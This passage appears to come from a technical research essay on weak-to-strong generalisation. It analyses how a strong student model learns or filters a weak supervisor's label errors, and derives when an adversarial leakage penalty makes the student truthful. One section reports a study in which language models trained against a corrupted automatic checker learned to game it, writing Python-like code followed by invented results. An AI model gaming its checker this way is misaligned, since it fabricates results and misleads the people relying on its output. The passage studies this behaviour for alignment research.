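- **As a penalty.** One version penalised the classifier when its gradients were hard to predict. With 80% of the MNIST labels wrong, its accuracy on correctly labelled test digits was 89.3%, against 87.2% for ordinary training. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that the classifier could affect this penalty only through the overall size of its last-layer activations, which was too weak an influence.
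- **As a replacement.** Another version updated the classifier with the predicted gradients, so the labels never reached it directly. The best variant was 97.7% accurate.

The gain was much smaller on a collection of clothing photographs with realistic errors in about 40% of the labels. Ordinary training reached 68.9% accuracy and the best variant 71.4%. Clothing is harder to classify than digits, which may explain part of the difference, but a smaller gain would also be expected if the errors follow from what is in the pictures. A network can learn such errors as a general rule. I(θ; W | X) doesn't count them as noise, so limiting that quantity doesn't remove them.

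### Memorised errors do not carry over to new questions

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measure the same kind of memorisation in a network's predictions. They calculate how much a prediction reveals about the noisy label to someone who already has the true one, as a share of the most it could reveal. With two possible labels, this is the truth-informed leakage, by the identity proved above. With ten digits, it is somewhat broader, because the noisy label shows which wrong digit replaced the true one as well as whether there was an error.

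One of their noise types always replaces a digit's label with the next digit, so each digit has only two possible labels and the match with leakage is exact. They derive a lower bound for this case, 1 − h(m)/h(ρ), where ρ is the share of wrong labels. This is the misfit bound divided by its maximum. While their networks were memorising the noise, the measured value averaged only about 0.05 above the bound, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the bound is close to the values measured in trained networks, at least for small networks on handwritten digits.

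Their main comparison is between training images and new ones. After 200 passes through data with randomly chosen wrong labels, the share was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training images. It was between 0.014 and 0.031 on images the networks had not seen, with fresh noisy labels drawn by the same random process. They attribute even that to a known bias in the estimate.

Memorising the noise still made the network less accurate on new images. With 20% of the labels wrong, its accuracy on them peaked at 97.3% after about six passes through the training data and had fallen to 85.5% by the end. The extra mistakes were unrelated to the errors in the new images' labels. A truth-informed adversary would therefore find almost nothing to penalise on new images, even though the student had become clearly worse, but it would find nearly all the memorised errors on the training images.

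Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, notes that memorising noise hardly affects accuracy on new data in some settings but lowers it significantly in typical deep learning. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a weak-to-strong setup with simple image networks. They find that when data are scarce, overfitting the weak labels can be harmless or harmful, depending on exactly how much data there is. When data are plentiful, the student corrects labels early in training, but training for too long can undo some of the improvement.

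A network that has memorised many wrong labels can still contain the correct rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. The wrong labels made the networks much less accurate on new sums. But the networks' weights followed wave-like patterns, and keeping only the strongest wave in each unit removed mainly the part that fitted the noise and restored near-perfect accuracy on new sums.

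*Reason to Rote* (2025) found something similar in language models trained on four-digit addition and two-step reasoning questions with some wrong labels. The models still computed the correct intermediate results when they gave a memorised wrong answer, and disrupting those computations also damaged the memorised answers. On training questions, the activations of a student that memorises weak labels may therefore contain both the truth and the weak label, which is all an adversary needs.

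### Random and systematic errors

The student has no stored label for a new question, so whether it reproduces the supervisor's errors there depends on what kind of errors they are. Systematic errors are those that someone could predict from the input. For automatic graders, *Checking the Checkers* defines the opposite case, a random error, as one that is independent of the question and the response once the correct verdict is fixed.

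When a supervisor labels questions, its errors are random if E is independent of X among questions with the same true answer. A student computes its answer to a new question from the question and from weights that it learned on other questions. Once the true answer is known, neither gives any information about a random error on the new question, so I(S; E | Y) = 0 for every student. In Example 1, the misfit bound then requires h(m) to be at least 0.722 bits, which rules out any misfit below 20%. The truthful student has a misfit of 20%, so no student can fit the labels on new questions better, and fit does not conflict with leakage in this case.

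The best probabilities are just as uninformative about the errors. If the errors in Example 1 are random, the student with the lowest cross-entropy gives 80% to the true answer on every new question. Its loss is 0.722 bits and its leakage is zero. It has learned how often the supervisor errs, but its output doesn't identify any of the errors. In Example 2, the best student gives 96% to "yes" on true "yes" questions and 64% to "no" on true "no" questions, and its leakage is also zero.

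Most supervisors probably make both kinds of error. Suppose 100 of the questions in Example 1 contain a double negative and the supervisor gets all of them wrong. Its other 100 errors fall at random on the remaining 900 questions, and both kinds of error are split evenly between "yes" and "no". On new questions like these, the best-fitting student repeats the double-negative errors and answers the others correctly. This student has a misfit of 10% and leaks 0.269 bits.

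No student can leak more than that on new questions, because S depends on the supervisor's errors only through X. In general, when the question settles the true answer,

H(E | Y) = I(X; E | Y) + H(E | X).

The first term on the right is the part of the errors that is predictable from the question, and it is the upper limit on leakage for new questions. The second is the unpredictable part, and a student that fits its training labels perfectly has to store at least that much information. Here the 0.722 bits divide into 0.269 predictable and 0.453 unpredictable. Low misfit forces leakage of both parts on training questions, but only the predictable part can cause a conflict on new ones.

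If the adversary examines the student on the student's training questions, it penalises memorised noise as well as learned patterns. Using fresh questions limits the penalty to learned patterns, so it tests more directly for imitation of the supervisor.

The error rate alone therefore says little about what a model will learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show this for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an automatic checker rewards the ones it judges correct. They trained language models on decimal arithmetic and deliberately corrupted the checker in different ways:

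- **Random errors.** Moderate rates slowed training but made little difference to the final accuracy.
- **Systematic rejections.** When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, training was also only delayed, because the models learned to avoid that format.
- **Systematic approvals.** When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at a lower level than usual. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, as the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result.

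A model trained against a checker can find the checker's mistakes, whereas a student trained on fixed labels can only copy the mistakes already in those labels. Either way, the model can learn only errors that follow a pattern.

The same distinction matters for human supervisors. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute about training AI systems through debate, points out that repeating a question enough times can overcome the noise in people's answers. But if people are systematically wrong about a question, repeating it doesn't help, and the procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

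### A textbook full of typos

In 2025 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, compared weak-to-strong learning to studying from a textbook full of typos. The student considers only grammatical hypotheses, so it can't predict the typos, which are usually ungrammatical. It has to accept some error, and it learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The typos represent random errors, and the student's misfit comes from not reproducing them.

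*A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (Chandok and Park, 2026) reports a case consistent with this. Chandok and Park trained models to imitate simulated annotators who marked dots in images. The annotators placed 9.2% of their marks wrongly and then undid them. A trained model working on its own made mistakes only 1.0% of the time. It had still learned what a mistake looked like, since it almost always clicked "undo" when put in a state where one had just occurred. However, the training data showed each mistake being corrected, whereas ordinary wrong labels come without corrections.

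Demski also raised the possibility that, in the analogy, a student who can't predict individual typos might still treat them as random noise and produce new ones at a similar rate. Whether this happens depends on how the student turns its probabilities into answers. If the 80% student in Example 1 draws its answers at random from its probabilities, it is wrong on 20% of new questions. This is the same error rate as the supervisor's, but the errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. Its misfit rises to 32% and its leakage stays at zero. If it always gives the likelier answer, it is the same as the truthful student.

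Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If a labeller sometimes answers at random and otherwise answers correctly, the best predictor under cross-entropy reproduces the labeller's mixture of right and wrong answers. Sampling directly from this predictor gives no improvement over the labeller, but favouring its most likely answer strongly enough does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with models trained on human chess games. Models that had seen only players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at around 1,500 when they almost always chose the most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

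Now suppose the typos are predictable because the printer has swapped "affect" and "effect" throughout the book. A student who knows only this book will learn the swapped spellings as correct. A student who already knows English can learn both the correct spellings and the book's spellings. If the exam is marked against the book, the second student scores best by writing the wrong word. Always choosing the most likely answer doesn't prevent this, because the most likely word in this book is the wrong one. Predictable errors therefore bring back the conflict between fit and leakage on new questions.

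Human mistakes seem to be partly predictable. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program that predicts human players' moves, and a separate network that predicts whether a player is about to make a serious mistake. That network did significantly better than the methods it was compared with. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in Maia's moves and found most of them, including a preference for captures and checks, though not the expected reluctance to move backwards. But *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version of the program, found bad moves harder to predict than good ones, since bad moves can be more random.

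Whether an error is predictable also depends on the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a mathematical example of two sets of supervisors with the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors form a pattern that the student can represent. A more capable student can represent more patterns, so errors that are effectively noise for a small model may be learnable by a large one.

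Demski draws a similar conclusion about the textbook. A student somewhat stronger than its supervisor may still be unable to imitate it exactly, because reproducing another model's mistakes can take far more ability than that model has. But Demski expects the student to learn the mistakes too if the gap in ability is large enough and there are enough labels.

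## Whether students in practice fit their supervisors' errors

The argument for a conflict depends on the student fitting the weak labels closely, but real students may not. A student that doesn't learn most of its supervisor's errors already leaks little information about them, so a penalty on leakage has little to reduce.

### How often students repeat wrong labels

When Burns and colleagues introduced the weak-to-strong setup, they measured whether students fit their supervisors' errors. The supervisors and students came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, and reward modelling, where a model predicts which chatbot answers people prefer.

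The improvement over the supervisor varied by task. On the language datasets, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap to the ceiling. On chess puzzles, students closed almost none of the gap when the supervisor was very small, but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. On reward modelling, they usually closed only about 10%.

In all three settings, agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which proves some leakage. A student that leaks nothing to the truth-informed adversary agrees with the supervisor most when it gives the more common weak label for each true answer. If the supervisor is usually right whichever answer is true, that label is the true answer, so the student's agreement can't exceed the supervisor's accuracy.

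For yes-or-no answers, we can also work out how many errors a student copied. Agreement counts the right labels it repeats plus the wrong labels it repeats. Accuracy counts the right labels it repeats plus the wrong labels it corrects. Subtracting gives

agreement − accuracy = wrong labels repeated − wrong labels corrected,

all as shares of the questions. A student therefore copies more than half of the supervisor's errors exactly when it agrees with the supervisor more often than it is right.

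Suppose a student in Example 1 is 86% accurate and agrees with its supervisor 84% of the time. It repeats 750 of the 800 right labels and 90 of the 200 wrong ones. If the ceiling is 92%, it has closed half the gap. If its answers are split evenly between the two classes, it leaks 0.116 bits per question to the truth-informed adversary, about a sixth of the perfect imitator's 0.722. So a student can agree with its supervisor suspiciously often and still be much closer to the truthful student than to the imitator.

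Burns and colleagues then looked separately at the questions the supervisor got wrong. Larger students repeated these errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity and the training rewarded them for matching the weak labels. The trend also appeared in the cross-entropy loss. Burns and colleagues point to a similar finding in distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs. Models there have difficulty fitting each other's predictions even when they have enough capacity.

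This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a stronger student fits everything better, including the mistakes.

### Accuracy can fall before the first pass is over

The students learned some of their supervisors' errors, and they learned them later in training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and applying them to new questions. Memorised labels can't explain the fall, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

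Burns and colleagues measured the harm from fitting the supervisor's errors by using true labels to choose when to stop training. On the language datasets, this closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than choosing the stopping point by fit to the weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues call this method cheating because a real weak supervisor has no true labels, but the results show that the student that best fits the weak labels is not the most accurate one.

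Large students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors than small students do, but they also lose accuracy during training. These findings are compatible because the first compares students of different sizes, while the second follows one student through training. A large student can end up with fewer copied errors than a small one and still have more than it had halfway through.

Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the true labels easier to recover from the student's activations. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear classifiers on the final layer's activations. These classifiers averaged 72% accuracy before fine-tuning and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. A student's activations can therefore contain more information about the true labels than its answers do, which matters for any adversary that can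 see the activations.

### Errors that are trivial or impossible to copy

Small language models make only one kind of error, so Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors. In one experiment, the student and its supervisors were linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The student used all of the features and each supervisor used only some, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

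The students barely improved on these supervisors, and they agreed with them at a rate well above the supervisors' accuracy. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the training data was limited and training included a mild penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student roughly matched the supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

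For the next test, Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels for the language datasets, with the same error rate as a real weak model but with the errors in different places. Students quickly learned errors placed on the longest questions. With errors from a real weak model, students often improved first and learned the errors later. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout.

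In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying a word. The average share of the gap it closed fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Adding the term that rewards confident answers raised this only to about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original questions.

What differed between these supervisors was how easily the student could express their errors.

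### When disagreement equals improvement

A mathematical result makes this precise for tasks where the answer is a number. Charikar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

All three quantities are average squared differences, the misfit from the weak labels and the two errors from the truth.

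For example, suppose two questions both have the true answer 4, and the student can't tell them apart, so it must give the same number for both. The number that best fits the supervisor's two labels is their average. The table shows what the student learns from two different supervisors.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's error | Student's answers | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 4 | 1 |
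| 7 and 5 | 5 | 6 and 6 | 1 | 4 |

Both supervisors are equally inaccurate, off by 3 on one question and by 1 on the other. The first supervisor's errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel in the average, while the second's have the same sign, so the student learns most of them. In both rows, the supervisor's error equals the student's error plus the misfit.

We can see why by plotting each pair of answers as a point, with the first answer on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The student can only reach points on the diagonal, where the two answers are equal. The truth is on the diagonal at (4, 4), and the first supervisor is off it at (7, 3). Training moves the student to (5, 5), the point on the diagonal nearest the supervisor. The line from (5, 5) to the supervisor meets the diagonal at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from supervisor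 to truth is the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth. Dividing each squared distance by two, the number of questions, gives 5 = 4 + 1.

The proof needs three conditions:

- **The truth is within reach.** Some setting of the student gives the true answers.
- **The student's options are convex.** If two sets of answers are available to the student, so is any weighted average of them.
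- **The student fits as well as it can.** It reaches the smallest possible squared error on the weak labels.

If the student can reach every point on a line or plane through the truth, the improvement equals the misfit exactly. With other convex sets, the improvement can be larger. Suppose the student in the example can't answer above 4.5. Training on the labels 7 and 3 then takes it to 4.5 for both questions, with a misfit of 4.25. Its error is 0.25 and the supervisor's is 5, so it has improved by 4.75, which is more than its misfit. In general, a small step from the student towards the truth stays within the student's options and can't bring it closer to the weak labels. The angle at the student between the truth and the weak labels is therefore at least a right angle, which makes the improvement at least as large as the misfit.

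The student in the table improves on its supervisor only because it cannot answer the two questions separately. A student without this limit would fit the labels 7 and 3 perfectly, with a misfit of 0 and an error of 5, the same as the supervisor's.

The theorem doesn't imply that increasing the misfit improves the student, because it only covers students trained to fit the weak labels. If something pushed the first student from 5 to 6, its misfit would rise from 4 to 5 and its error from 1 to 4. A penalty that moves a student away from the weak labels helps only if it also moves the student toward the correct ones.

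Charikar and colleagues tested the result on artificial data and on predictions of molecular properties. They kept the strong model's internal features fixed and trained only a final linear layer, which satisfies the convexity condition. The improvement was close to the misfit in both settings. For one molecular property, they compared students trained by eight different supervisors and picked the student with the smallest supervisor's error minus misfit. That student was the most accurate, but its error was 1.07, while the theorem would have guaranteed an error of at most 0.90 if all its conditions had held.

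They also swapped the models, so that the one with better features supervised the other. The misfit now matched the *loss* of accuracy, because the labels were nearly correct and the student was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. This also happened when they gave both models very little data to learn features from, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A student's disagreement with its labels therefore suggests an improvement only when the student has the better features.

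### Extending the result to yes-or-no questions

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to classification. Misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no question, with p and q as the two probabilities of "yes", it is

D(p‖q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If the student gives 50% to "yes" and the supervisor gives 90%, it is 0.74 bits with the student first and 0.53 bits with the supervisor first.

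Mulgund and Pabbaraju show that the student's cross-entropy loss on the truth is lower than the supervisor's by at least D(student‖supervisor). They again assume that the student can represent the truth and that the set of functions it can learn is convex. They also assume that training minimises D(student‖supervisor). Ordinary training minimises D(supervisor‖student), so the theorem doesn't cover the students that Burns and colleagues trained.

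Reversing the order also makes the divergence infinite whenever the supervisor gives only a flat "yes" or "no" and the student is less than certain. The theorem therefore needs a supervisor that reports probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%.

Convexity is also harder to satisfy, because averaging the probabilities from two standard classifiers usually gives probabilities that no single classifier of that type can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k classifiers on the strong model's features. The guarantee then holds up to an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

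Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with k = 100, using the small GPT-2 language model to supervise three larger versions on four datasets. As the students got larger, the misfit increased and the loss on true labels fell, but the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement. They attributed much of this gap to the strong models' inability to match the true labels fully, since even students trained on those labels had a noticeable loss. When they replaced the true labels with the answers of the best strong model, the misfit and the improvement matched more closely.

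The most important case for the conflict between fit and leakage is when the student can express the supervisor's answers exactly. The best-fitting student then copies the supervisor, with no misfit and no improvement over it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that their theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

### Errors that cost extra mistakes to copy

A student may be flexible enough to copy any single error but unable to copy many of them without fitting the other weak labels worse. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies students that usually give the same answer to similar inputs, such as two paraphrases of a sentence. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one paraphrase and labels the others correctly. To copy the error, the student has to get the other paraphrases wrong too, which worsens its fit to the weak labels.

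How much this helps depends on how the wrong labels are mixed in with the right ones. Lang and colleagues measure the mixing with a number c, which they call expansion. If c is 0.8 for the questions with a given true answer, then for any large enough group of correctly labelled questions that the student could get right, the share of all wrongly labelled questions that neighbour the group is more than 0.8 times the share of all correctly labelled questions that are in it.

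This implies a lower limit on misfit. Suppose c is 0.8 in Example 1 and the student always gives neighbours the same answer. If it gets all 800 correctly labelled questions right, it must also get more than 160 of the wrongly labelled ones right, because they are neighbours of questions it answers correctly. It therefore disagrees with the supervisor on more than 16% of questions. Getting some of the 800 wrong would let it copy more of the supervisor's errors, but would add more disagreements than it removed, so longer training can't bring the misfit down to 16%.

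Lang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's true error that uses the same idea. If α is the supervisor's error rate and the student always treats neighbours alike, the bound is

student's error ≤ misfit + α · (1 − 1.5c),

as long as the misfit isn't too large. Without any expansion this is just misfit + α, which is what one would get by adding up the worst cases.

A test of the theory used film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it used "horrible" more often. The student was a linear classifier that used features from a pretrained language model. The table gives the worst results from five training runs, counting only reviews the rule could label.

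| True label | Expansion (c) | Rule's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 35% |

On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the rule's errors. On positive reviews, it contradicted the rule far more often but was slightly less accurate, so many of the labels it contradicted must have been correct. A student can therefore filter out a supervisor's errors in one class but not the other.

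The choice of student also mattered. A classifier that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly, including its mistakes, by putting a large weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring every other word.

### Inherited and filtered errors

These results have a common structure, which *Accuracy Is Not Value* works out exactly for linear students trained with squared loss. It splits the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second. If F is the error the student would make even with true labels,

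student's error = F + inherited error

improvement on the supervisor = filtered error − F.

In the example with two questions, F is zero because the student can give the true answer of 4 to both. The inherited error is 1 with the first supervisor and 4 with the second. Now suppose the true answers differ slightly, so that F is 2, and the supervisors' errors stay the same. The student's error becomes 3 with the first supervisor and 6 with the second. Each supervisor's own error is 5, so the second student is now worse than its supervisor.

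When F is not zero, the misfit no longer reliably measures improvement, because the student also disagrees with the weak labels where it can't express the truth. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an example with two possible truths that fit the same weak labels. The student gives the same answers in both cases, with a misfit of 1, but its error is 3 lower than the supervisor's under one truth and 1 higher under the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies, so people need some correct labels to tell whether a student's disagreements are corrections, as they do to train the adversary.

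Which of the teacher's errors a student inherits can also depend on how much data the student sees. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a linear teacher and a linear student of the same type, both trained until they fit their data perfectly. The student can still beat the teacher, but only if the number of teacher-labeled examples is within a certain range. With too few examples, the student learns too little of the task, and with too many it can reconstruct the teacher, including the effects of noise in the teacher's own training data.

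Giving the student more features than the teacher doesn't always remove the upper limit. In some cases extra examples still eventually hurt the student, while in others the number of features keeps the student from copying the teacher, and extra examples help. The paper also cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

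### Where the penalty meets resistance

The conflict is mild when the student can't easily reproduce the supervisor's errors. This is true of random errors, and of systematic errors that depend on features the student lacks or that the student could copy only by getting many similar questions wrong. In these cases, the student that fits the weak labels best on new questions reproduces few of the errors, so the penalty reduces fit only slightly.

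The conflict is severe when the errors are easy to express, such as when they depend on the length of the question or when the question contains the supervisor's opinion. Copying the errors is then the easiest way to improve the fit, and the penalty opposes the training loss on every one of them. More weak labels and longer training tend to make this worse, because they make the student more likely to learn the pattern.

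Most of the language-model evidence here is from the mild end, and it may not carry over to human supervisors. The students that Burns and colleagues tested had learned from human writing, and nothing in their pretraining taught them to predict the mistakes of smaller language models. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their results look too good. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, which would make human errors easy to copy. Their students also date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. If current models can also predict human judgment well, fitting the labels would work against the penalty most strongly when the supervisors are human, which is the case that motivated the penalty.

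## What the student settles on as the penalty grows

The conflict is worst for a student that can easily copy its supervisor's errors. Suppose a student can work out both the true answer and the supervisor's answer to any question. It could output either one, or mix them. Which it does depends on the penalty weight λ, how training measures fit, and whether training reaches the optimum.

### The two-player objective

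The student minimises L_fit − λ · L_adv and the adversary maximises it. The truth-informed adversary does best by predicting an error with a probability equal to the actual share of wrong labels among questions with the same S and Y. Against that reply, as derived earlier, the student in effect minimises

L_fit + λ · I(S; E | Y),

its loss on the weak labels plus λ times its leakage.

The penalty is in bits only because the adversary uses a logarithmic loss. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) sets up a similar game with squared errors, where under best replies the penalty becomes a maximal correlation, the strongest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) points out that an adversary of limited capacity enforces independence only approximately.

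This form of the objective also assumes a sequential game, in which the model that produces the output moves first and the adversary responds. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) describes this kind of game in the same way. The optima below all assume this order, which real training only approximates.

### How the two terms push on a single question

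Example 1 has 500 questions whose true answer is "yes". The supervisor labelled 400 of them "yes" and 100 "no". Suppose that early in training, the student gives "yes" a probability of 50% on all of them, and the adversary estimates a 20% chance that each label is wrong. Suppose also that the adversary has begun to treat a lower probability of "yes" from the student as a sign that the label is wrong.

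We can differentiate both terms with respect to the student's score for "yes", the number that a logistic function turns into a probability. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes that the adversary's score falls by one whenever the student's rises by one. A positive number means training raises the student's score.

| Weak label | Questions | Push from the fit | Push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
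| yes (right) | 400 | +0.5 | −0.2λ |
| no (wrong) | 100 | −0.5 | +0.8λ |

On a wrong label, the fit pushes the student toward the supervisor's "no" and the penalty pushes it back toward the truth. The two cancel when λ is 0.625. The terms also conflict on right labels, where the penalty pushes the student away from the truth, though only a quarter as hard. Across all 500 questions, the penalty's pushes add up to zero (400 × 0.2 = 100 × 0.8), so it moves the scores in the two rows closer together but doesn't determine where they meet. Only the fit, with its 400 right labels against 100 wrong ones, pushes that meeting point toward "yes".

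Zhang and colleagues noticed that adding the two gradients can produce a step that still helps the adversary, because the fit may outweigh the penalty. Their update rule therefore changes the fit gradient first. With g for the gradient of the fit and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both taken with respect to the predictor's weights, the predictor descends along

g − (the component of g along h) − α · h,

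where α plays the role of λ and can change during training. The middle term removes the part of the fit that would affect the adversary, and the last term works actively against the adversary.

When a student answers yes-or-no questions with a single score per question, g and h on any one question are both multiples of that score's gradient with respect to the weights. Removing the component of g along h then removes all of g, so the student learns nothing from the weak label, whether it is right or wrong. In a large batch, g and h are sums over many questions and usually overlap only in part. The effect of the projection therefore depends on the batch size, and λ alone no longer determines where the student ends up.

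### The optimum when training counts disagreements

Let L_fit be the misfit, m, and let the adversary know the truth. In Example 1, the lowest possible leakage at a given misfit is 0.722 − h(m), the bound from the argument that a good fit must encode the errors. The student's problem is to minimise

m + λ · (0.722 − h(m)).

This is a standard problem in data compression. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) derives the fewest bits per symbol needed to describe a sequence of yes-or-no symbols if a share D of them may be wrong. If a share p of the symbols are "yes", this minimum is H(p) − H(D), as long as D is no larger than either p or 1 − p. Here the sequence is the weak labels on questions with the same true answer, and the student's answers are the imperfect description. The misfit is D, and the leakage is the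 number of bits.

The slope of h(m) is log₂((1 − m)/m), so the minimum is where λ · log₂((1 − m)/m) = 1, or

m = 1 / (1 + 2^(1/λ)).

The misfit grows with λ until it reaches 20% at λ = 1/2. At that point the leakage is zero and the penalty cannot fall further, so a larger λ has no effect.

We also need to know *which* labels the student contradicts. *Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding over Unknown Channels* (2026) gives the best description explicitly. In Example 1, the student's true error is then (0.2 − m)/(1 − 2m), and the 1,000 questions divide as follows.

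| λ | Misfit | Leakage (bits) | Wrong labels corrected, of 200 | Right labels contradicted, of 800 | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.722 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1/4 | 5.9% | 0.399 | 49 | 9 | 16.0% |
| 1/3 | 11.1% | 0.219 | 98 | 13 | 11.4% |
| 2/5 | 15.0% | 0.112 | 140 | 11 | 7.1% |
| 1/2 or more | 20% | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

So with this adversary and this measure of fit, the penalty works as its proposers hoped. With each increase in the penalty, the student fits the weak labels less closely and becomes more accurate.

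Because the student contradicts a few correct weak labels, the adversary can't be certain that a false answer means the weak label was wrong. It could be certain if the student only ever corrected mistakes. The student contradicts correct labels because the penalty pushes it away from the truth on those questions, and it stops doing so once λ reaches 1/2.

Small penalties have very little effect. At λ = 1/10 the misfit is about 0.1% and the true error is still 19.9%. Each disagreement adds one unit of misfit and removes log₂((1 − m)/m) bits of leakage. The first few disagreements remove many bits each, but the number soon falls below ten, and a student with λ = 1/10 stops there. At λ = 1/2 the student continues until a disagreement removes only two bits, which happens at a misfit of 20%.

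### How the threshold depends on the supervisor

The value 1/2 belongs to a supervisor that errs on 20% of questions. For an error rate ρ that is the same in both classes and below one half, the student becomes truthful at

λ = 1 / log₂((1 − ρ)/ρ).

The penalty needed is 0.32 when the supervisor's error rate is 10%, 0.82 when it is 30% and 1.71 when it is 40%. Worse supervisors need heavier penalties because each disagreement with them hides less information about their errors.

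When the error rates differ between the classes, the thresholds differ too. In Example 2, the supervisor gets 4% of the true "yes" questions and 36% of the true "no" questions wrong. The student becomes truthful on the first group at λ = 0.22 and on the second at λ = 1.20. At λ = 1/2, which is enough in Example 1, the student is still wrong on about 133 of the 500 true "no" questions.

If the supervisor is wrong more than half the time in one class, no penalty weight makes the student learn the true labels. A student that reveals nothing about the supervisor's errors fits the weak labels best by giving each example the more common weak label for its true class, and in this class that label is wrong. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* that rejected less than a quarter of invalid feedback are supervisors of this kind, so under a heavy penalty a student trained on their labels would approve all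 feedback, valid or invalid.

### An abrupt switch under log loss

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss, and then the gradual path in the table disappears. The student now outputs a probability. The last step of the argument for the conflict showed that, for every student,

L_fit + leakage ≥ H(E | Y).

The quantity to minimise can be rewritten as

L_fit + λ · leakage = (L_fit + leakage) − (1 − λ) · leakage.

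Suppose first that λ is below 1. The bracket is at least H(E | Y), and leakage is at most H(E | Y), so the total is at least λ · H(E | Y). The perfect imitator attains this bound, since its loss is zero and its leakage is H(E | Y).

When λ is above 1, the factor (1 − λ) is negative, so leakage adds to the total, which is therefore at least H(E | Y). A student reaches this minimum if it leaks nothing and predicts the true answer with the right confidence. In Example 1, this means assigning 80% probability to the true answer, for a loss of 0.722 bits.

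Imitation is therefore optimal up to λ = 1, and truth is optimal from there on. At λ = 0.9, the imitator's total is 0.650 bits and the truthful student's is 0.722. At λ = 1.1, the totals are 0.794 and 0.722. If we take the more likely answer as the student's answer, the student's true error drops directly from 20% to zero at λ = 1.

The two measures of fit lead to different results because they trade fit for leakage at different rates. When training counts disagreements, the first ones reduce leakage a lot and later ones reduce it less, so there is a best place to stop for each λ. Under log loss, a student on the boundary always gives up exactly one bit of fit for each bit of leakage it removes, so if removing some leakage is worthwhile at a given λ, removing all of it is too.

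For the same reason, the switch comes at λ = 1 whatever the supervisor's error rate, and the same is true in Example 2. If only some of the errors are predictable, the switch still comes at λ = 1, but the jump is smaller. One example is the supervisor that gets all 100 double negatives wrong and makes another 100 errors at random. On new questions, the best student below λ = 1 copies the double-negative errors and leaks 0.269 bits, and the best student above λ = 1 leaks nothing.

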